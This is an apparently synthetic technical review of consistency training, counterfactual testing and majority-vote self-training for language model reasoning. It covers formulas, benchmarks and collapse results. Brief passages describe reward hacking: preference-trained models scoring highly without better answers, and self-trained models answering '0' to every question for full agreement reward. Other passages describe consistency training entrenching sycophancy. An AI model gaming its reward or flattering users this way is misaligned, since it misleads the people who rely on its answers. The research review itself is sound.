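# Consistency training and counterfactual reasoning for correcting language model reasoning

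## Background: how models reason, how they are trained, and what counts as correcting an error

Consistency training methods reward a language model for giving matching outputs, or forming matching internal states, on related inputs or across several attempts at one question. Related inputs may be two wordings of a question, or the same question with and without an irrelevant hint. The main advantage of these methods is that they don't require checked answers, which cost money and don't exist for some hard problems. Counterfactual methods instead change something in a question, or suppose that something had happened differently, and test whether the model's answer changes as it should.

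Researchers use both consistency training and counterfactual reasoning to correct errors in reasoning, but a model can be consistently wrong. Training a model to give consistent answers may remove a mistake it makes occasionally, but it may also reinforce one it makes nearly every time. The main question about these methods is when each outcome occurs, and that depends on how the model arrives at its answers.

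### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the mechanics in a tutorial. At each step the model computes a raw score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

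The program that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The number T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. In the tutorial's toy example, a customer-service system has four possible next tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The highest-scoring token, which would look up the customer's order, has an 87% chance at temperature 0.5 but only a 45% chance at temperature 2. The chance of the lowest-scoring token, which would deny the request, rises from about 0.1% to about 8%. At temperature 1, the program draws a token other than the highest-scoring one more than a third of the time.

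A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer. The model samples each line of reasoning, and each line becomes part of the input for the next. If the model writes 7 × 8 = 54, every later step builds on 54 unless the model goes back and fixes it. Small risks add up over a long solution. If each of twenty steps is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right only about two-thirds of the time. Because the text is sampled, two runs on the same question can diverge at a single token and finish with different answers.

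Setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means always taking the top-scoring token, removes the random draw, but outputs can still differ. A server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order gives slightly different results, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Hydari and Iqbal credit this explanation to the company Thinking Machines Lab. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities across several processors, batch sizes and models. The effect was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so hardware noise matters mostly when no token is strongly favored.

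One run is weak evidence about what a model can do. If one model solves a problem in three runs out of eight and another gives the same wrong number in all eight, testing each once may produce a wrong answer from both, even though their faults are different. A wrong answer that recurs across samples or rewordings is a stable error, and comparing the model's answers with one another will not reveal it.

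### How training changes the answers

Before the training described here, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then adjust its parameters further in three main ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a response for each prompt, and training makes the tokens of that response more probable. The responses may come from people, a stronger model, or the model itself. When the model's own answer is treated as correct for training, it is called a pseudo-label. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes good examples from bad ones, so training makes wrong pseudo-labels more probable too.

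Preference training starts from human judgments of which response is better. A separate reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as moving human judgment into a reusable evaluator. Preference training works for essays and advice, where no answer key exists. But the scores are only a proxy for what people wanted, and a model can learn to score highly without giving better responses.

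Reinforcement learning with gold labels needs questions whose correct answers are known. The model samples a solution, and a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the gold label. The solution gets a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A penalty usually limits how far the model drifts from where it started. In this basic form, the program checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step gets full reward.

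What the training does with those ones and zeros is worth seeing in numbers. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a widely used rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Suppose the model samples eight solutions and three are correct. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ within the group, is √(3 × 5)/8, about 0.484. Each solution's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

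- a correct solution gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29
- a wrong solution gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77

Training then makes every token of the three correct solutions more probable and every token of the five wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these scores. The correct solutions' scores are larger in magnitude because correct solutions are rarer in the group, and all the scores sum to zero.

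If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average and the update is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates that about 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. One variant of the rule, DAPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more. Another, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, which would give scores of +0.625 and −0.375 in the example. Under any of these rules, gold labels can't directly repair a stable error, because if the model never samples the right answer, there is nothing to reinforce.

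The same arithmetic shows the risk of training without gold labels. Suppose the five wrong solutions all end in the same number, and training uses the most frequent answer (the majority vote) as its pseudo-label. The five wrong solutions now earn the reward and score about +0.77 each, while the three correct ones score −1.29. Although only the source of the label has changed, training now makes the wrong solutions more likely and the correct ones less likely.

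### What "correction" can mean

Papers on this subject use "correction" to mean repairing an answer, choosing among answers, or training a better model. A method that works for one of these may not work for another.

Repair starts from an existing answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested a version in which the model writes a draft, then receives a second prompt containing the question, the draft and an instruction to review the draft and give an improved final version. A fair measure of repair has to count both the errors it fixes and the correct answers it spoils, since a model that rewrites freely will spoil some.

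In selection, the model produces several candidate answers and a rule picks one without changing it. Africa and Mani also include such a rule, which samples three responses and keeps the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. Selection works only if a right answer is among the candidates and the rule favours right answers over wrong ones. A high probability under the model is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that the model's confidence correlates with its accuracy.

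Correction through training means that the model makes fewer errors on its first attempt at questions it has not seen. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with about eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems with gold labels. Its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.6% on MATH500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, and from 27.8% to 87.3% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Much of the GSM8K gain probably reflects learning to finish with an answer in a form the checker can read, since a model that already solves most competition problems is unlikely to fail school-level ones because it can't do the arithmetic. A higher score after training can come from better reasoning, better presentation, or more reliable use of an ability the model already had.

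Developers can also combine these methods by fine-tuning the model on repaired or selected answers as pseudo-labels, as Africa and Mani did. Fine-tuning then builds any errors from the repair or selection into the model's parameters, along with the correct results.

### What "counterfactual" can mean

The word "counterfactual" also has three uses, and one problem illustrates them all. A train that leaves at 9:00 and travels 120 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour arrives at 11:00.

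A counterfactual input is an altered version of the question, which a tester uses to see whether the answer changes as expected. If the tester raises the speed to 80 kilometres an hour, the answer should change to 10:30, but if the tester adds the remark "I'm fairly sure it gets in at noon", the answer should stay at 11:00. The model answers both versions and the tester compares the outputs, so the model need not reason about anything hypothetical.

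Counterfactual inference means working out what would have happened in a given case had one thing been different. Suppose a train due at 11:00 on Tuesday arrived at 11:20, after a broken signal held it for fifteen minutes. Had the signal worked, the train would have arrived at 11:05, because the other five minutes of delay had a different cause that a working signal would not have removed. A model has to infer that remaining delay from what happened and include it in the imagined case. A model that handles every change of speed correctly may still output 11:00.

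A counterfactual critique prompts the model to assume that one of its own steps is wrong and to look for the error. This is meant to make the model check a step it would otherwise pass over. However, the step may be correct. For example, if the model has written that 120 divided by 60 is 2 and too readily accepts that this line contains an error, it will turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Where consistency training came from

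Consistency training is older than chain-of-thought models. By the mid-2010s, researchers in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, were training classifiers to give the same output with and without a little noise in the input. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, replaced the noise with realistic variation. For text they used back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence from English into French and back, usually producing a paraphrase. Their training objective penalised both wrong predictions on the labelled examples and any difference between the model's predictions on an unlabelled text and on its paraphrase.

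The model needed twenty labelled examples to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative with an error rate of 4.20%. The previous record, set with 25,000 labelled examples, was 4.32%. The result depended heavily on the starting point. The 4.20% came from a version of BERT, a language model of that period, that had already trained on unlabelled reviews and reached 6.50% without the consistency term. When the model started from random parameters, the same method reduced the error rate from 43.27% to only 25.23%.

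Xie and colleagues also explained why the method should work. They treated each text as a point, with a line between any two texts that are paraphrases of each other. The consistency penalty spreads labels along these lines, so one labelled example can determine the labels of a whole connected cluster, provided that paraphrasing never changes the correct label. It can't determine the labels of a cluster with no labelled example. Many later methods for language models use no labelled examples and rely on the model's existing answers instead, whether or not those are right.

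Soon after, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues measured the consistency of language models' factual answers in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). They built ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns that express 38 relations in different words. They gave fill-in-the-blank models pairs such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on", and counted how often the two completions matched. BERT-large's completions matched on 61.1% of pairs, and it was accurate on 48.1% of facts. A rule that always gives the most common answer for a relation scored 100% for consistency and 23.1% for accuracy. BERT-large was also sometimes consistent but wrong, as when it named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings. These figures describe older models and don't show how often current models contradict themselves.

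Elazar and colleagues then trained the smaller BERT-base for consistency on three relations and tested it on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. The consistency penalty accounts for only part of these gains, because the same extra training without it reached 60.9% consistency and 46.9% accuracy. On a separate reading-comprehension test with paraphrased questions, the more consistent model did no better than the original.

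They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the consistency penalty and removing the ordinary language-modelling objective. Consistency rose to 80.8%, but accuracy fell to 16.9%, below the 24.4% that the most-common-answer rule scored on the same relations.

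## What consistency does and does not show about correctness

When Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base on the consistency penalty alone, the model became much more consistent but lost most of its accuracy. This could happen because the penalty compares the model's outputs only with one another, not with the right answer.

### The general objective

Africa and Mani write the quantity that consistency training minimises in a general form:

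L = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is a question, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two variations of it, such as two wordings or two rounds of sampling. The function f extracts what the developer wants to compare, such as the model's final answer, and d measures how much two of these outputs differ. E is the average over questions and pairs of variations. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make L small.

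To turn this into a training method, a developer has to make four choices. One is what to vary: the wording, the answer format, an irrelevant cue, or only the random draw. Training can remove only the contradictions that these variations reveal. If a developer varies only the English wording, L is zero for a model that gives the same answer to every English wording but a different answer in French.

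The developer also chooses what must agree. Requiring only the same final answer lets the model reach it in different ways, while requiring the same full text penalises the model for solving a problem in two valid ways. Some methods compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally to produce its output, and don't use the answer.

The measure of disagreement depends on what the developer compares. For final answers, it can be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, which makes L the disagreement rate. For activations, Africa and Mani use the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers.

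The remaining choice is how to enforce agreement. Training can pull both outputs towards each other, or hold one fixed as a target and move only the other. A developer can also filter the training data. One method that Africa and Mani tested prompts the model for each answer in a plain format, as a chain of thought and as structured data, and keeps a sample only if the plain answer agrees with at least one of the others. This choice strongly affects accuracy because it determines which answer is kept when the answers disagree.

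The formula contains no gold label. If f is the final answer, a model that answers "0" to every question has an L of zero, whatever the developer varies.

### What a disagreement proves

Inconsistent answers put a lower bound on a model's error rate, even without an answer key. Suppose every question has exactly one right answer, and a model gives different answers to two phrasings of the same question on a fraction D of the questions. At least one answer in each conflicting pair is wrong, so the error rates on the two phrasings add up to at least D, and their average is at least D/2. For example, if a model contradicts itself on 30% of questions, at least 15% of its answers across the two phrasings are wrong.

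Perfect agreement among a model's answers does not show that they are correct. A model that always answers "0" never contradicts itself but is wrong about nearly everything. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hypothetical model with a perfectly coherent picture of a world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre.

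The same asymmetry appears in older work on classifiers. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, studied pairs of yes/no classifiers trained independently on different samples of data. If the chance of error on an item is e, two such classifiers disagree on it with probability 2e(1 − e), since one has to be right and the other wrong. Averaging over items gives limits on the overall error rate:

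(1 − √(1 − 2D))/2 ≤ error rate ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2D))/2

If the disagreement rate is 30%, the error rate must be between 18.4% and 81.6%. The lower limit is slightly tighter than half the disagreement rate (15%), but the upper limit is too loose to be useful. If the disagreement rate is zero, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

In practice, disagreement can be more informative than these limits suggest. In *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, Jiang and Baek (2022) trained the same network twice with different random seeds. The disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error rate, but it was close to the error rate. This result probably doesn't carry over to one model given two phrasings of a question. Two training runs can produce networks that make different mistakes, whereas a false belief stored in one model's parameters can affect its answers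 to both phrasings.

### A worked example

Imagine that a tester puts two phrasings of each question to a model and sorts the pairs of answers into four groups.

| Answers to the two phrasings | Share of questions | Accuracy within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 100% |
| Exactly one right | 24% | 50% |
| Same wrong answer | 10% | 0% |
| Two different wrong answers | 6% | 0% |

The model's accuracy is 60% plus half of 24%, or 72%. The two answers differ on 30% of questions, so a tester without an answer key could conclude that the error rate is at least 15%. The true rate is 28%. Ten of the missing 13 percentage points come from questions with the same wrong answer twice. The other three come from questions with two different wrong answers, where the D/2 calculation counts only one error.

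Suppose training settles every disagreement by picking one of the two existing answers and changes nothing else. If it picks the right answer in a fraction w of the cases where exactly one answer is right, the new accuracy is 60% + 24% × w. Accuracy stays at 72% if w is one half, rises to 78% if w is three quarters, and falls to 66% if w is one quarter. It can't exceed 84%, because neither phrasing produced the right answer on the remaining 16% of questions.

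In all of these outcomes, the model's answers to the two phrasings match on every question, so a test of consistency alone would give a perfect score whether accuracy had fallen to 60% or risen to 84%. Training could raise accuracy above 84% only by correcting answers that were wrong under both phrasings. Researchers have reported gains of this kind in some experiments that used agreement as a training signal.

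### How consistent models are

Two models with the same accuracy can have very different numbers in those four groups. *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) measures consistency as the probability that a model is either right on both of two paraphrases of a problem or wrong on both. This probability is 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)], where θ is the model's accuracy across the paraphrases of one problem. A model with 80% accuracy scores 100% if it gets every paraphrase right on four problems in five and every paraphrase wrong on the rest. It scores 68%, the lowest possible at that accuracy, if it gets four paraphrases in five right on every problem.

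The ParaNLU dataset has 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense problems, such as judging whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. The most accurate model tested, a fine-tuned version of the 2019 model RoBERTa, scored about 90%. On three of the dataset's four parts, it was more consistent on paraphrases written by other models than on those written by people, which varied more in vocabulary and sentence structure. Benchmarks that rely on machine paraphrases may therefore overstate consistency.

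*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) is a larger benchmark that does use machine paraphrases. Choi took multiple-choice questions from four existing datasets and had two commercial models each paraphrase them, which gave three wordings per question, including the original. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then answered each wording with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if this model was right in all eight orders for exactly one or two of the three wordings. About a third of the candidate questions passed, leaving 10,274.

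RoParQ's consistency score, XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of a question, averaged over questions before taking the logarithm. Each extra point means that the average standard deviation is half as large. On the mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score of ten models, 5.16, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of about 0.03. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the lowest, 1.92, which corresponds to about 0.26. Part of that gap arises because Choi chose questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered inconsistently. The score also doesn't measure whether the stable answers are right, so a model that got every question wrong would have a standard deviation of zero and an infinite score.

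In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show how much average accuracy can hide when questions are paraphrased. They tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. An automatic pipeline discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original or changed its meaning. Human annotators agreed that 92–98% of a sample of about 1,250 paraphrases asked the same thing as the original. The models always took their top-scoring token, so random sampling could not explain differences between their answers.

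Average accuracy usually differed by no more than five percentage points between the original wording and the paraphrases, but results for individual questions were much less stable. Up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 80.6% on the original wording of GSM8K's school-level problems and 82.1% when its most common answer across all wordings was used. The two methods gave different answers on 12.7% of questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

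Besides paraphrases, questions about the order of events can reveal contradictions. Lin and colleagues took sets of 20 dated items and asked twelve models which item in each pair came first. They then looked for an order of the items that fit all of a model's answers. No such order exists if a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A. The inconsistency score is the share of answers that contradict the best order they could find. On a set of ancient items, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5%, GPT-4o 13.7% and Llama-3-8B 25.9%. The scores for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o fell to about 1% on recent items. A model that reversed the true order of every pair would score zero, because its answers would all fit a single order.

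For the spatial version, Lin and colleagues asked about the relative positions of US cities and states. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o contradicted themselves on fewer than 2% of pairs, while several smaller models exceeded 50% in the east–west direction. They also tested positions on a fictional map. The prompt gave enough information to work out every answer, so the score for this test is an ordinary error rate. GPT-4o made no errors when given each place's coordinates. When given only the distance from each place to the next, which it had to add up, it got 73% of the east–west comparisons wrong. The newer reasoning model o4-mini made no east–west errors in either case.

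More recent models handle simple rewording well but still have trouble with logical rewriting. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families of five questions each. A family might start with the rule that rain makes the ground wet, add that rain is falling now, and ask whether the ground is wet. The other versions add a double negation, reverse the expected answer, or replace the rule with its contrapositive (if the ground is dry, no rain is falling). A model passes a family only if it answers all five questions correctly. In tests run in April 2026, the results were:

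| Model | Accuracy on the original question | Families with all five right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Some drop is inevitable, because a model must answer all five questions correctly to pass a family. If GPT-5.4-mini had answered every version with 98.9% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would still have passed 95% of families. It passed only 60.3%, so the rewritten questions were harder for it. It did worst on the contrapositive, with a pass rate of 72.4%, compared with 98.7% for changes that keep the logical structure, such as switching to the passive voice.

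Giving the models more room to reason before answering raised GPT-5.4-mini's overall score to 85.4%, but GPT-5.4's stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", where it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250. Gu and Chen count all 119 as errors. Some could be correct under modern formal logic, where "all A are B" doesn't imply "some A are B" because there might be no A.

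Errors in the tests are a wider problem for these measurements. *FormInv* (2026), which tests models on restated mathematical theorems, reports that faulty paraphrases inflated the 22% failure rate it measured in one category. It also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was 86% accurate but answered inconsistently on half the theorems. Across nine models, accuracy and inconsistency had a correlation of −0.965, so more accurate models were also more consistent. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model that makes few errors can't contradict itself often. By the formula that Srikanth and colleagues use, a model with 98% accuracy always scores at least 96% for consistency.

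The pattern is weaker for agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents were only modestly consistent in whether they succeeded on repeated attempts at a task, and that larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

### The argument that consistency training corrects reasoning

These measurements show that models have plenty of disagreements for training to settle. Whether settling them corrects errors depends on four claims:

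1. A model's errors vary more than its correct answers do.
2. The answer that training aims for is right more often than the answer it replaces.
3. The improvement carries over to questions outside the training set.
4. Training damages nothing else.

Intuitively, errors vary more because a question with one right answer has many wrong ones. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025) rely on this idea for mathematics problems in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They had twelve models answer GSM8K questions in the original wording and in several versions the models had rewritten themselves, then took the most frequent answer. Every model scored higher than with one ordinary prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 79.7% to 83.8%. Some of the gain came from the rewriting, since one rewritten version alone gave 81.2%, but voting added more.

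Stable errors are the main objection to treating consistency as evidence of correctness, and they may become more important as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as stable if a model gave the same wrong answer, allowing for differences in wording, as its top choice and in all 15 random samples. They tested Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of stable errors stayed level or rose slightly, so stable errors made up a growing share of the total.

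Tan and colleagues then tested a detector that flags an answer as doubtful when repeated samples differ in meaning. Its score is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so guessing would give 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on stable ones. They sampled only one wording of each question, at a fairly low temperature of 0.5, so rewording the questions might expose some of the stable errors, though it won't always help. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) inserted misleading passages into graduate economics exam questions and asked each model every question five times. Models without a reasoning mode tended to return the same misled answer each time, while models that reason by default varied their answers more. The passages reduced the accuracy of both kinds of model by a similar amount.

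A second model might catch errors that the first one repeats. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. But *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that particular errors on everyday reasoning problems were remarkably similar across the language models it tested, so agreement between models is also limited evidence of correctness.

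The second claim, that the target is better than the answer it replaces, corresponds to w being above one half in the worked example. The target usually comes from the same model, so it can have the same fault. Africa and Mani make this point about training a model to give the same answer with a misleading cue as it gives without one. If the model already agrees with users too readily, its answer without the cue may be sycophantic too.

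In the results from Faghih and colleagues, whether taking the most common answer across wordings improved accuracy depended on the questions. On GSM8K, where most of the models were right most of the time, this majority vote was more accurate than the average wording for all 13 models. GPT-4.1 rose from 89.7% to 93.6%. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that every model usually got wrong, the vote was less accurate than the average wording for 11 of the 13. GPT-4o fell from 17.4% to 16.3%. The scoring exaggerates this drop, because Faghih and colleagues grouped all wrong answers to factual questions together, which made it harder for the right answer to be the most common. Still, a majority vote can only favour the right answer if the model gives that answer often enough.

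Whether training helps also depends on which answer the target replaces. Even on GSM8K, the vote was less accurate than the answer to the original wording for 12 of the 13 models. The paraphrases may have been slightly less clear, or the models may have seen the original questions during training. Either way, training towards the vote would have improved the answers to the paraphrases and slightly worsened the answers to the originals.

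Whether an improvement carries over to new questions depends on which changes to a question the model has learned to ignore. Gu and Chen's results suggest that training on ordinary rewording would do little for logical consistency, because GPT-5.4-mini already handled the passive voice almost perfectly but still had trouble with the contrapositive. Machine-written paraphrases may not prepare a model for the more varied ones that people write. The model that Elazar and colleagues made more consistent on factual questions did no better on paraphrased reading-comprehension questions.

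There is also evidence that consistency training can make models worse in other ways. Choi fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check its answers against a paraphrase, and its consistency score on mathematics rose from 1.92 to 2.32 while its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Africa and Mani found that consistency training increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it in models they had deliberately made sycophantic. Models trained to ignore changes in wording also risk ignoring changes in meaning, which is harder to notice. Adding "not" to a question is a small edit that should reverse the answer, but the consistency objective contains only pairs whose answers should match, so it does not reward the model for changing its answer.

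## Agreement among a model's own answers as a training signal

Agreement among a model's answers can serve as a training signal even when the question is not reworded. Researchers first used the majority vote among several sampled solutions to choose an answer, and later used it to train the model.

### Majority vote at answering time

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022. The method samples several chains of thought from the model for a question and selects the most frequent final answer.

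Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five independent samples has a 60% chance of being right. The vote is right if at least three samples are right, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. If each sample has only a 40% chance of being right, voting lowers accuracy to 32%. With 25 samples, the two figures become 85% and 15%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy would stay at 50% however many samples the model drew, because the gains and losses would cancel out.

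When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one wins a vote among the model's answers if it is more common than any single wrong one. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, sampled 64 solutions from Qwen3-4B-Base for each of the 134 hardest problems in MATH500. A single solution was right 18.5% of the time. The most common answer was right on 29.2% of problems with four samples, 44.3% with 16 and 50.3% with all 64, because the model's wrong answers were scattered.

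Part of that gain probably has nothing to do with reasoning. A solution with no readable final answer counts as wrong when scored on its own but is left out of the vote. At the start of training, about a third of this model's solutions to the training problems had no readable answer.

### Training on the vote

Voting multiplies the compute needed for each answer by the number of samples. Training the model on the result of the vote is meant to make a single sample give the answer that a vote over many samples would have chosen.

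*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* describes training a model on pairs of its own solutions to favor the more common answer. For example, if five of eight solutions to a problem end in 42 and one ends in 17, training can make a solution ending in 42 more probable relative to the one ending in 17. The updated model then answers new problems to produce more pairs. On the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, this method narrowed the gap with training on gold labels, and adding ordinary supervised training improved the results further. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, a trained Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the 70-billion-parameter version.

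Other methods use the majority vote to set the reward in reinforcement learning. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave each solution a reward of 1 if its answer matched the majority and 0 otherwise. In TTRL, or test-time reinforcement learning, the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward in a method called Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), mostly on separate training problems. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and was updated once. The updated model wrote the next set of solutions, so the pseudo-labels changed as the model did.

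Wilson and colleagues collected results that compare these methods with gold-label training:

| Method and model | Before training | Majority-vote reward | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.3% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| SRT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 78.5% | 78% |
| SRT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.7% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| SRT, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 43.0% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| SRT, Qwen3-14B-Base | 52% | 71% | 86.5% |

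The TTRL figures are averages over three mathematics tests, and the SRT figures are approximate MATH500 scores that Wilson and colleagues read off a graph. The comparison in the first row favors majority-vote training, because the TTRL model trained on the test questions while the gold-label model trained on other problems. In the other rows, majority-vote training produced 55% to 100% of the gain from gold-label training.

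*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2025) also compared TTRL with gold-label training, using three models already tuned to follow instructions. For each model, the two methods' MATH500 scores were within one percentage point of each other. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, rose from 47.0% to 51.0% with majority votes and to 51.8% with gold labels.

The improvements also carried over to new problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. With each training set, majority-vote training at its best roughly doubled the model's original accuracy on the test problems. With two of the sets, it matched the best accuracy from training with gold labels. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems mostly from a competition-training website, it reached about 75% of the final gold-label accuracy before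 the model began to get worse.

### Collapse

After 400 to 600 training steps on DAPO, accuracy on the test problems fell sharply, while the reward for agreement suddenly rose and the model's outputs moved far from the original model's. A model trained on gold labels kept improving past this point. Shafayat and colleagues read some of the outputs and found near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

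This is an example of collapse, in which a model earns full reward for agreement while its accuracy falls sharply. According to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, if training keeps rewarding the majority answer to a single question, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

If five of eight samples share a wrong answer, training on agreement may raise that to six of the next eight, and later to seven. Once all eight agree, the error is stable, and gold labels that could have corrected it at the beginning no longer can.

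The proposition doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to different questions. As Shafayat and colleagues point out, doing so also earns the maximum reward, and it may be much easier to learn than solving every problem.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, but its performance collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it gave "0" as its final answer to every question. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. Both solutions earned full reward because all the samples for each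 question agreed on 0.

In these two solutions, the fault was in the final answer, not in the reasoning, which the reward didn't check. The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw was worse because the reasoning had also turned into near-random text.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of labelled questions to detect this kind of failure, and stopping training when accuracy on them peaks. Other remedies change how the pseudo-label is chosen. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, accept a majority answer as the pseudo-label only when agreement is strong, and use negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, check solutions with an external tool so that a popular wrong answer doesn't become more common with each round of training. Co-rewarding takes each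 pseudo-label from the model's answers to a rephrased version of the question.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

The early success of majority-vote training is harder to explain than its later collapse. When Wilson and colleagues began training Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's majority answer was right on only about a third of the training problems. Majority-vote training still improved the model's single-sample accuracy almost as much as training on gold labels did.

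Wilson and colleagues trained the model twice from the same starting point, once with each kind of reward. Both runs used the same mathematics problems in the same order, with 256 problems per step and 16 solutions to each. They explain the similar results by looking at the whole batch. The model's response to any one problem depends on parameters shared by all the problems, and each update combines the changes from every problem in the batch.

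In batches of 64 to 128 problems, each problem accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. This measure grows with the square of the size of the change, so the contribution would still be only about 3–9% on a linear scale. For 76 problems in the first batch whose majority answer was wrong, Wilson and colleagues estimated that the majority-vote update would still make the right answer more likely on 82% of them, because the effect of the other problems outweighed the wrong label.

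#### Shrinkage and misdirection

An update is a long list of changes to the model's parameters, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) × G_gold + E

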